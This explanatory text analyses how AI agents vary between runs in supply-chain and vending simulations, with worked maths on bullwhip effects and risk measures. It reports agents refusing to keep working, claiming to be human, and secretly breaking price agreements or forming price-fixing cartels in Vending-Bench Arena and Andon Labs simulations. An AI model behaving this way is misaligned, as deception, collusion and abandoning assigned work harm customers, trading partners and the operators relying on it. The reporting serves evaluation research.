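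A purchasing agent also has to make choices that its prompt leaves open. Long and colleagues told each Beer Game player its stock, the cases it owed, the latest order from downstream and its own last order and delivery. They prompted the retailer to minimise costs, but did not say how to forecast demand or whether to count beer already on its way. Suppose a player wants 32 cases in total and has 8 in stock and 16 on the way. It needs to order 8 more, but will order 24 if it forgets the beer on the way. Both definitions of volume in Gao and Xiao's experiment were defensible, but forgetting that beer is a mistake, and an agent that does so in some runs but not others will sometimes order three times as much as it needs.

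### One over-order, week by week

An invented example shows how such an error spreads. Customers buy 4 cases every week, and each of the four players holds 12 cases and orders 4 a week. Deliveries arrive the usual three weeks after an order, and the factory's production also takes three weeks. In week 3 of one run, the retailer orders 20 cases instead of 4.

The wholesaler receives that order in week 4. It has 12 cases in stock and 4 arriving, so it ships 16 and owes 4. It then orders 36 cases: 20 to cover a possible repeat of the large order, and 16 to deliver the 4 it owes and refill its stock to 12. The distributor and the factory follow the same rule when the large order reaches them. Afterwards each player counts everything it has on order, finds that it has far too much, and orders nothing until the surplus is gone.

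| Player | Order received | Shipped at once | Still owed | Order placed | Highest stock later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, week 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Wholesaler, week 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| Distributor, week 5 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 68 | 56 |
| Factory, week 6 | 68 | 16 | 52 | 132 | 88 |

Each supplier doubles the excess, from 16 cases to 32, 64 and 128, because it orders once to replace the missing beer and again in case demand has risen. The mistake looks cheap in the retailer's own records, because the retailer pays 18 in extra storage and is back to normal by week 10. The factory first owes up to 52 cases and then holds 88 cases from week 9 to week 22. By week 25 the mistake has cost the factory 760, about 42 times what it cost the retailer.

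Only one decision in this run was random. All later differences come from applying a fixed rule to a different stock level. A real agent could also make a new mistake in each of these unusual situations. In week 5, for example, the wholesaler's shelf is empty but 40 cases are on their way. An agent that looks only at the shelf will order another 12, which will move the run further from the normal one.

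### Agent bullwhip and decision bullwhip

To measure this growth, let $q_{k,t}$ be the order that stage $k$ places in week $t$, with $k=1$ for the retailer and $k=4$ for the factory, and let $D$ be the demand path. Long and colleagues apply the law of total variance, which earlier split the variance of an agent's costs, to these orders:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q_{k,t}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}[q_{k,t}\mid D]\bigr)}_{V^D_{k,t}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(q_{k,t}\mid D)\bigr]}_{V^\epsilon_{k,t}}.$$

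The demand-driven part, $V^D$, is the variance in average orders from one demand path to another. The decision-driven part, $V^\epsilon$, is the variance that remains between runs on the same path.

Suppose customers buy 4 cases a week in half of all runs and 8 in the other half. In week 15 the factory orders an average of 5 cases when demand is low and 13 when it is high. The variance of its orders is 10 across the low-demand runs and 30 across the high-demand runs. The two averages each lie 4 cases from the overall mean of 9, so the demand-driven part of the variance, $V^D$, is 16. $V^\epsilon$ is the average of 10 and 30, or 20, which brings the total variance to 36. Long and colleagues note that the classical remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as smoothing demand and sharing sales data, mainly reduce the demand-driven part. In this example, removing that part entirely would still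 leave a variance of 20.

Agent bullwhip, unlike the classical bullwhip effect, compares the same week across runs. Long and colleagues define it with two ratios:

$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{k,t})}{\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{k-1,t})}, \qquad \Phi_k(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{k,t+1})}{\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{k,t})}.$$

The subscript $r$ marks variance across runs. If $\Psi_k(t)$ is above 1, orders vary more between runs at stage $k$ than at the stage below it. If $\Phi_k(t)$ is above 1, the variance at stage $k$ grows from one week to the next. For the retailer, $\Psi$ is undefined when demand is fixed, because the variance of customer demand, its denominator, is then zero.

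Suppose one run in ten contains the over-order of 20 cases and the other nine are normal. The retailer's orders in week 3 then have a variance of about 23, and the factory's orders in week 6 have a variance of about 1,475, which is 64 times as much. Within week 6, however, the retailer, wholesaler and distributor have all stopped ordering in the bad run, so each has a variance of only 1.44, and $\Psi$ is 1 for the wholesaler, 1 for the distributor and 1,024 for the factory. Ratios from a single week can be erratic because a disturbance takes a week to reach the next stage, so an average over many weeks is safer.

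Decision bullwhip is the growth of the decision-driven part, $V^\epsilon$, from stage to stage. It overlaps somewhat with agent bullwhip, which Long and colleagues define for runs with identical demand, where the demand-driven part is zero, but later describe as the combined result of demand and decisions. When demand is the same in every run, the growth in agent bullwhip across stages is decision bullwhip. The distinction is useful when demand differs between runs, as it does from month to month in a real firm.

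### How fast the variance must grow in a simple model

Long and colleagues also prove a lower bound on decision bullwhip in a simplified supply chain. Each player forecasts the orders it will receive, sets a target for its stock plus beer on order, and orders the difference. The forecast and target are:

$$\hat q_{k,t} = \lambda\, q_{k-1,t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat q_{k,t-1}, \qquad S_{k,t} = \theta\,\hat q_{k,t} + \epsilon_{k,t}.$$

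$\lambda$ is the weight of the newest order in the forecast, and $\theta$ is the number of weeks of expected demand the player wants to cover. The decision shock, $\epsilon$, is the amount by which the agent happens to aim too high or too low that week.

The model assumes that delivery times are fixed and orders can be negative, as if players could send beer back. Shocks average zero, have variance $\sigma^2$, and are independent across players and weeks and of demand. With the same $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2$ at every stage, the decision-driven variance at stage $k$ is at least

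$$V^\epsilon_k \ge 2\sigma^2 \sum_{m=0}^{k-1} \Gamma^m, \qquad \Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}.$$

The factor 2 arises because a player that aims one case too high orders one case too many this week and one too few next week, so each shock enters its orders twice. $\Gamma$ measures how the next player, the supplier, responds. When an order is one case larger than usual, the supplier orders one extra case to replace it and another $\theta\lambda$ cases because its forecast has risen, then gradually reduces later orders by the same $\theta\lambda$ cases in total. With $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, it orders 1.9 extra cases at first, followed by reductions of 0.27, 0.19, 0.13 and so on. The squares of these numbers add up to $\Gamma$, which is about 3.75.

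The factory's bound has four terms: its own noise, the distributor's noise amplified once, the wholesaler's twice and the retailer's three times. For these settings:

$$1 + 3.75 + 14.1 + 52.9 \approx 72.$$

The retailer's bound has only the first term, so the factory's bound is about 72 times as large. Removing the retailer's noise entirely would lower the factory's bound by 74%, while removing the factory's own noise would lower it by just over 1%.

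| Weeks of demand covered (θ) | Weight of the newest order (λ) | Γ | Factory's bound relative to the retailer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | close to 0 | about 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.69 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.75 | 72 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 5.09 | 164 |

Players who react less to the newest order pass on much less noise. Longer delays increase this noise because players have to cover more weeks of demand. Setting $\theta = 3$ suits a two-week delivery with weekly orders, and $\theta = 4$ also allows for the week an order takes to reach the supplier in the Beer Game.

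As the first row shows, cautious forecasting doesn't fully solve the problem, because four players add four sets of noise even if none of them amplifies anything. Long and colleagues therefore argue that decisions can become the larger source of variance when forecasts change slowly. Their theorems give lower bounds for each source. If demand and decision shocks have the same variance, the factory's bounds at $\lambda = 0.3$ are 198 for the demand-driven part and 143 for the decision-driven part, in units of that variance. At $\lambda = 0.1$ they are 8 for demand and 21 for decisions. Because these are only lower bounds, the comparison is a rough guide.

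The result also isn't a forecast for a real supply chain, because it assumes that orders can be negative, and that assumption fails almost immediately. If customers buy 8 cases a week and the retailer once aims one case too high, the factory in the model with $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.3$ orders about 15 cases three weeks later and −2 the week after. A real factory can't order less than zero, so it corrects the surplus slowly, as in the week-by-week example. Cutting orders off at zero makes their downward swings smaller but keeps the extra beer in storage longer, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

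The model also leaves out panic. Its players base their orders on stock plus beer on order minus beer owed. A late delivery does not change that total, so an empty shelf has no effect on them if enough beer is on its way. Long and colleagues report that untrained language models overreact to backlogs and overlook beer on order, and this rule captures neither behavior.

Correlated errors could raise or lower the variance of the wholesaler's orders, which is 10.3σ² when errors are independent. If the retailer and wholesaler both aim too high by the same amount in the same week, the variance falls to about 6.5σ², because the retailer's large order arrives while the wholesaler is already correcting its own mistake. If the wholesaler instead aims too high one week later, when it sees the large order, the variance rises to about 18.5σ². This second pattern is probably more realistic for agents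 that overreact to large orders.

Long and colleagues also prove that in this model the variance at each stage never falls from one week to the next, but its growth soon becomes negligible. With $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the retailer's variance is constant from week 2, and the factory's reaches about 99% of its final level by week 5. The model explains growth from stage to stage much better than it explains a build-up that lasts for months.

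### What happened with fixed demand

To test whether language models behave in a similar way, Long and colleagues first compared the orders in 30 runs of the standard game with Qwen-3 4B in all four roles. The retailer's orders differed only slightly between runs, but in week 15, for instance, the spread grew at every stage above the retailer. It also grew over time, for example at the distributor.

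Customers bought the same amounts in all 30 runs, so differences in demand caused none of the variation between runs. But the jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases a week in week 5 could have caused it indirectly, because the agent had to decide whether the increase would last. If it treated the increase as permanent in some runs and temporary in others, the runs would diverge even though demand was identical. Such an agent would be unreliable after sudden changes but might be steady when demand is stable.

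In the second experiment, Long and colleagues held demand at 4 cases every week, so the agents had no change in demand to misjudge. Their orders still differed substantially between runs. These differences were again modest near the retailer and larger upstream and in later weeks. Decision bullwhip therefore does not require differences in demand or a sudden rise in demand. The agents' own choices are enough to produce it, as their effects pass through stock, unfilled orders and deliveries.

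That result establishes the effect but not its size. Long and colleagues chart the spread without giving variances, so nobody can compare it with the factor of 72 or any other prediction of the model. They also don't say how many runs used constant demand. The build-up they describe seems to last longer than the linear model allows, possibly because the model leaves out backlogs and forgotten deliveries.

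It is also unclear how much of the upstream spread comes from amplification. The factory agent may vary more because it receives erratic orders, or because it makes worse decisions when it can't see customers. Replacing the other three players with a fixed ordering rule would help separate these explanations. Token noise is probably not the whole cause, since taking the most common of 10 or even 100 sampled orders did not remove the spread. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable rule for managing stock. If so, the problem is similar to the one in Gao and Xiao's experiment, where agents on the same model disagreed mainly because they had chosen different methods.

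## How a long run collapses

In the Beer Game, runs drift apart week by week as small differences in stock and orders build up. In a longer task, a run can also end abruptly because the agent stops doing the job. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine language models run a simulated vending machine and recorded many such endings. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents and lets them run real shops.

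### A simulated vending business

The agent starts with 500 dollars and pays a daily fee of 2 dollars. It has to find wholesalers through a web search, order by email and wait a few days for delivery. It then tells a second program, which simulates a human helper, to stock the machine and set prices. No single step is difficult. Each tool use advances the clock by 5 minutes to 5 hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth: its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

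Each model had five runs. These models are all old now, but Backlund and Petersson published a worst run for every one of them. Some of their results, in dollars:

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,217.93 | 476.00 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 906.86 | 369.05 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | 844.05 | 844.05 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
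| GPT-4o mini | 582.33 | 420.50 | 473 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 571.85 | 476.00 | 89 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 373.36 | 264.00 | 23 | 8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than two and a half times the human result, but its worst run ended at little more than half the human result. Only three of its five runs increased their net worth. The other two must have ended between 476 and 500, so the three good runs averaged about 3,375, and the overall average of 2,218 is far from the average of either group. OpenAI's o3-mini gained less on average, but four of its five runs grew, to an average of 1,041. The fifth ended at 369.

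Even the good runs look weaker when measured by cash instead of net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, much of the apparent profit was unsold goods, because Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it already had stock in storage. Only one of these two models' ten runs ended with more than 500 dollars in cash, and it was a different run.

The worst scores also understate what a collapse would cost a real business. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing but lost only 24 dollars. Time in the simulation advances only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that stops using tools also stops paying the daily fee, while a real shop would still owe rent.

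The human figure comes from one person who worked for five hours, completed 67 simulated days and was still selling at the end. At the same profit of about 5 dollars a day, that person would have passed o3-mini's average by day 80 but would have needed most of a year to reach Sonnet's. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than the models, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely. One run can't confirm that, and a 67-day run has less time to go wrong than the longest o3-mini run, which lasted 222 days.

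Conditions also varied somewhat between a model's five runs, because another model, GPT-4o, wrote the suppliers' emails and the sales formula included random noise. These differences could make one run somewhat more profitable than another, but they hardly explain a run with no sales.

### From a late delivery to a closed business

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson traced began with the same small mistake. After placing an order, the agent receives an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that day it tells its helper to stock the machine, but the goods may not arrive until later, so the helper reports an error. The right response is to wait, which costs one day's fee. The agents instead treated the error as a sign of something much worse, tried a remedy that couldn't help, and eventually stopped trading.

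Long and colleagues found nearly the reverse mistake in the Beer Game, where untrained models overlooked beer that was already on its way. In both cases the agent fails to distinguish stock it has ordered from stock it has received.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run is the most extreme example. The agent had also misread the rules, expecting the business to fail after ten days without a sale rather than ten days without paying the fee. It still had more than $470 when it gave up.

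| Message | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 190 | Searched the web for emergency contacts |
| 193 | Emailed an imaginary executive team about the coming collapse |
| 245 | Announced that it was closing the business |
| 311 | Complained that the 2-dollar fee was still leaving its account |
| 359 | Wrote to the FBI to report the fee as a cybercrime |
| 391 | Refused to continue |
| 1,076 | Sent an empty message, after which the run ended |

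Nearly two-thirds of this run came after the agent had refused to work.

Other agents responded to trouble differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It threatened legal action every day, and by message 1,460 it was demanding $30,926.50 within one second over a $272.50 order. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone to resolve a delivery it considered missing, which was still on its way. Later, for about 1,300 messages, it wrote the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them, which had no effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half of its starting money. In another weak Sonnet run, the agent blamed its poor sales on the machine's location and started researching permits for a new one.

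A delay of a few hours probably became so destructive because an agent chooses its next step based on text that includes its own earlier output. After writing twenty emails about a crisis, it is likely to write another, and the one email confirming the delivery is a small part of what it reads. The simulation did little to interrupt this. An agent that stopped using its tools received an automatic message to continue, with no facts about its stock or money.

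Some agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Around message 1,081, it reread a delivery email, noticed that it had arrived after the failed attempt to restock, and went on to make some sales.

Lack of money doesn't seem to be the main cause of these collapses. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the model sold no more than before and often waited for the next day. Its sales were slightly higher when it started with $2,500 instead of $500, but its runs varied too much for a clear conclusion.

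### Whether a full memory causes the collapse

Limited memory is a plausible cause of the collapses, because the agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history. They could write notes, but often used them poorly. Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary of each day and never read it again.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input can't be the only reason runs collapse. Across the nine models, the average day on which a model's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the average day on which its sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

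That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation supports it only weakly, because the figure depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, and its memory didn't fill until day 111. Across the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are also identical to the cent, which suggests that both come from a single run.

The higher correlation doesn't prove that a full memory causes the failures, either. A model that writes little per simulated day takes more days both to fill its memory and to reach 2,000 messages, so the two dates would tend to rise together even if memory had nothing to do with the failures.

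A full memory could also cause failures after a delay. Each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent might lose a supplier's address on day 50 and not need it until day 90. Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after their memory had filled, which fits this explanation. Checking which facts each agent had lost before it failed would give better evidence than these averages.

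Andon Labs has since raised memory as a possible cause again. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at "high" reasoning effort than at "max". At "max" the model wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the software had to replace its history with a shorter summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot more as a result, but the setting also changes how the model reasons. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such improvement at lower effort for Claude Fable 5, so memory may matter only for some models.

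### Vending-Bench 2

The second version of the test lasts a simulated year. It adds suppliers that try to cheat, late or missing deliveries, and customers who ask for refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

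Scores have risen. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took the lead with an average of $11,181.87 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, though that figure doesn't come from an actual human run. The record is about 18% of that estimate.

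Newer models don't always do better. Opus 4.8, from May 2026, did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid over 9,000 dollars for a "membership", more than Opus 4.6 had on average at the end of a year. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. An owner would notice within days that the agents that collapsed in 2025 had stopped trading, but could easily miss Opus 4.8's losses because it was still sending orders and writing plans.

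Published results reveal little about how often current models still collapse. Epoch AI's headline score is a five-run average. Reports on Opus 5 in TechFeed, TechRepublic (*Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, 2026) and Vending Times (*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026) give its mean score but not its worst run or standard deviation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has no section on Vending-Bench. An average of 11,182 could come from five similar runs, or from four runs near 13,850 and one that ended with the 500 it started with.

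Andon Labs writes that Fable 5's runs all fell in roughly the same band, well below Opus 4.7, at every effort setting. The model therefore seems to be consistent but mediocre at this task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally gave "max" as the model's best setting for this test, and Anthropic corrected that to "high" two days later. Because the runs were so close together, the choice of setting probably matters little.

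### Agents in competition

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic and Vending Times appear to present the $11,182 as Opus 5's result in this contest. TechFeed attributes that figure to the single-agent test and reports Arena balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechFeed is probably right, because TechRepublic also says Sol won.

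The three agents, Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3, made price agreements and broke them. All of them bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 ended one agreement with Kimi K3 but didn't tell it for a week, and both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices during that time. Opus 5 also paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol paid $655.

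A test for deployment would have to count such conduct separately, because it raises the bank balance. Competition also makes the balance harder to interpret. Kimi K3's low result reflects both its own decisions and those of two rivals that broke their agreements with it, so a firm can't infer from that result how Kimi K3 would do among other competitors.

An agent's conduct can differ from run to run as much as its profit does. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Opus 4.8 often wrote that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real money.

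### How the risk grows with time

A firm that has tested an agent for a month will want to know its chances over a year. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that a run has not collapsed by time $t$. The hazard is the rate at which runs collapse at a given moment, among those still going. With a constant hazard $h$,

$$S(t) = \exp(-ht).$$

An agent with a constant hazard is as likely to collapse in its tenth month, if it survives that long, as in its first. Agent B's 54% chance of twelve good months in a row also assumes a constant hazard.

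The hazard could also fall over time, for instance because most collapses happen while the agent is still working out how to order and restock. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines fail, allows for this:

$$S(t) = \exp\bigl[-(t/\tau)^k\bigr], \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{\tau}\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{k-1}.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The table shows three agents, each with a 90% chance of surviving the first month.

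| Chance of no collapse after | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.7) | 90% | 80% | 69% | 55% |
| Steeply falling hazard (k = 0.5) | 90% | 83% | 77% | 69% |

A firm that records only whether each run survived the month can't tell which of these agents it has, even after a thousand runs. It would need longer runs, or at least the dates when the failed runs collapsed.

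The original Vending-Bench gives some reason to expect the hazard to fall over time. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without making a sale, while the fifth sold about 445 items. The first delivery seems to be unusually risky, and an agent that gets past it has a successful example in its history to follow. But the risk may rise again later. o3-mini had long idle periods, and its net worth began to drop at around day 150. Neither formula fits a hazard that falls and then rises. Both also treat a collapse as final, although Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from one.

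### What time horizons suggest

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes figures that bear on the same question. It gives a model many separate tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. If failures came from a constant hazard, the ratio between the two would be the same for every model:

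$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.32.$$

For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is at most 0.19. With a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon would be over 5 hours. On a Weibull curve the ratio is $0.32^{1/k}$, so $k$ is about 0.69 or less, which means the hazard falls over the course of a task.

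For a given 50% horizon, a hazard that falls during the run ($k < 1$) means higher success rates on very long tasks but lower ones on short tasks. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% chance of success on tasks of up to 14 minutes. With $k = 0.69$, that limit drops to about 2 minutes. These figures extrapolate a long way from two points and should not be read as forecasts, but they show that an agent with a long 50% horizon can still fail often on short tasks.

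The low ratio also doesn't mean that a run becomes safer as it goes on, because METR pools tasks of different difficulty, which can lower the ratio by itself. Suppose that an agent breaks down once every 5 hours on average in half of all tasks and once every 100 hours in the other half, with a constant hazard in each. The pooled 80% horizon is then about 2.4 hours and the 50% horizon about 11.2 hours, a ratio of 0.21. The overall hazard falls only because the agent fails the difficult tasks early, so the runs that remain are mostly easy ones. Similarly, a shop that an agent has run well for six months may have reliable suppliers, and the agent could struggle once it has to find new ones.

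The figures for Mythos Preview are also near the limit of what METR can measure, since it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. METR reads both horizons from one curve fitted to all of a model's results, so the shape of that curve influences the ratio. Models also fail some long tasks because they lack a necessary skill, not because the tasks are long. METR's results are consistent with a falling hazard, but a shop owner can't use them to predict how long an agent will keep a business going.

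### Shops with real money

A Claude model also ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, as part of Project Vend, which IntuitionLabs describes as a collaboration between Andon Labs and Anthropic. Anthropic's June 2025 account lists several expensive decisions. The agent passed up an offer of 100 dollars for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about 15. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and it gave staff discounts even though almost all of its customers were staff. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop's net worth fell from about 1,000 dollars to a little under 800.

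The agent dropped the claim to be human and went on trading, so this wasn't a collapse like those in Vending-Bench. Many of its losses came from customers who talked it into discounts. That couldn't happen in the original Vending-Bench, where a formula determined how much customers bought.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) puts their combined sales at over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, but this is revenue and doesn't show whether they made a profit. AI agents decided what to stock, where to buy it and what to charge, and took customer requests over Slack. They could also pay Andon Labs' staff to help with orders and restocking.

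Andon Labs has since given agents physical shops to manage. According to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, one agent, Mona, had sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and lost money on an event it took on for publicity. Judging whether that was a good result would require knowing the shop's costs.

One shop's accounts, even if complete, would be little help in estimating how often such shops fail. If half of all shops run by a certain agent collapsed within a year, the owner of a surviving shop couldn't tell that agent from one that never fails. No one can restart the same shop with the same customers to see what else might have happened. Operators also often change the model, its instructions or its tools while the shop is open, so the later results may come from a different agent.

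A single real deployment is much better than a simulation at revealing problems that the simulation's designers didn't expect. Simulations can then repeat those problems many times at little cost. Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 builds on lessons from real deployments, and its agents must now deal with dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds.

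## Measures of spread, tail loss and consistency

A firm that has simulated an agent many times has to summarize the results in a few figures, and its choice of figures can determine which agent looks safer. Agent B, the purchasing agent from the earlier examples, costs 800 a month in 19 runs out of 20 and 4,000 in the other. Suppose agent C costs 263 a month in half the runs and 1,657 in the other half. The last row of the table assumes a small firm with an income of 1,100 a month and 2,000 in the bank.

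| Measure | Agent B | Agent C | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 960 | 960 | Equal |
| Standard deviation | 697 | 697 | Equal |
| CV | 73% | 73% | Equal |
| Worst of 30 runs, on average | 3,313 | 1,657 | C |
| 95% value at risk | 800 | 1,657 | B |
| 95% CVaR | 4,000 | 1,657 | C |
| Chance of ruin within a year | 20% | 15% | C |

### Standard deviation and CV

For costs $C_1, \dots, C_n$ from $n$ runs with mean $\bar C$, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation are

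$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-\bar C)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{s}{\bar C}.$$

Both use every run, so they detect general unsteadiness well. But they can't distinguish B from C, because many moderate deviations can add up to the same total as one large one.

The CV also depends on which costs are counted. If the shop adds a fixed rent of 1,000 a month to its costs, B's CV falls from 73% to 36%, although B makes the same decisions. CVs are therefore comparable only between tests that count the same costs.

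The coefficient of variation (CV) does not measure tail loss. In Long and colleagues' results for the three untrained Beer Game models, Qwen-3 4B has the lowest CV, but its worst run is the furthest from its mean in standard deviations.

| Model | CV | Worst of 30 runs, above the mean | The same in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 26% | 1,262 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 4,717 | 2.7 |
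| Llama 4 Maverick | 52% | 4,886 | 2.3 |

In 30 draws from a normal distribution, the largest value is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. A firm that budgeted for Qwen-3 4B's mean plus two standard deviations would have set aside 2,397, but the worst run cost 2,847. Qwen-3 4B is still the safest of the three in money terms, but its low CV is a poor guide to how far a bad run can be from a typical one. The distance from each model's mean to its worst run depends on a single run, so these estimates are rough.

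### The worst run and value at risk

The simplest tail measure is the highest cost in $n$ runs, $\max(C_1, \dots, C_n)$. This loss occurred in an actual run, so a developer can read the transcript to find out why. But the measure doesn't show how often such a loss occurs, and it tends to rise with the number of runs. B's worst run costs 1,524 on average in a set of 5 runs, 3,313 in a set of 30 and 3,981 in a set of 100. The worst of five runs in Vending-Bench is therefore a milder test than the worst of 30 in the Beer Game.

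Banks prefer value at risk (VaR), which is the quantile of the loss at a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{x : P(C \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

VaR estimates the same quantity however many runs the firm makes, unlike the worst run. But B's 95% VaR is only 800, because a quantile doesn't reflect the size of the losses beyond it.

Adding up separate VaRs can also understate a firm's combined risk. Suppose a retailer has two shops, each run by its own independent copy of B. Their combined cost is 1,600 with a probability of 90.25%, 4,800 with 9.5% and 8,000 with 0.25%. The 95% VaR of the combined cost is 4,800, three times the sum of the shops' separate VaRs. A retailer that set aside 800 for each shop would run short in almost one month in ten.

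### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of a chosen share of the worst runs. Of the worst 10% of B's runs, half cost 4,000 each and half cost 800 each, so the 90% CVaR is 2,400. If the 4,000 runs cost 40,000 each instead, the CVaR would be 20,400, while the 90% VaR would remain at 800.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, whose paper of 2000 Long and colleagues cite in their discussion of tail risk, showed that CVaR is also the solution of a minimisation problem:

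$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_x\left\{x + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-x,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

For B at the 90% level, take $x = 800$. The cost exceeds 800 by 3,200 in 5% of runs, so the average excess across all runs is 160. Dividing by 0.10 gives 1,600, and adding 800 gives 2,400. Any other $x$ gives a higher result, for example 2,500 for $x = 1{,}000$. With this formula, a computer can search for $x$ and a better ordering policy at the same time, so developers can train a system to reduce its CVaR directly.

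CVaR gives a sensible result for the two shops. Their combined 95% CVaR is 4,960, less than the 8,000 from adding their separate CVaRs, because the two copies rarely have a bad month at the same time.

Long and colleagues don't report CVaR, the average cost in the worst 5% of runs, but their published figures put limits on it. The worst 5% of 30 runs is one and a half runs, so the worst run counts fully and the second-worst counts half. The second-worst run costs at most as much as the worst, and at least as much as the average of the 29 runs excluding the worst. CVaR was therefore between 2,412 and 2,847 for Qwen-3 4B, between 7,017 and 8,644 for GPT-5 mini, and between 7,227 and 8,912 for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen-3 4B is clearly the safest on this measure, while the ranges for the other two overlap almost completely.

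CVaR depends on a level that someone has to choose. B's CVaR is the full 4,000 at 95% but only 1,120 at 50%, which understates how large B's worst losses are. CVaR also needs many runs, because most of them fall outside the tail it averages.

### Probability of ruin

A firm with limited cash mainly needs to know whether it will run out. Let $W_t$ be its money at the end of month $t$ and $w$ its starting balance. The probability of ruin within $T$ months is

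$$\psi(w, T) = P(W_t < 0 \text{ for some } t \le T \mid W_0 = w).$$

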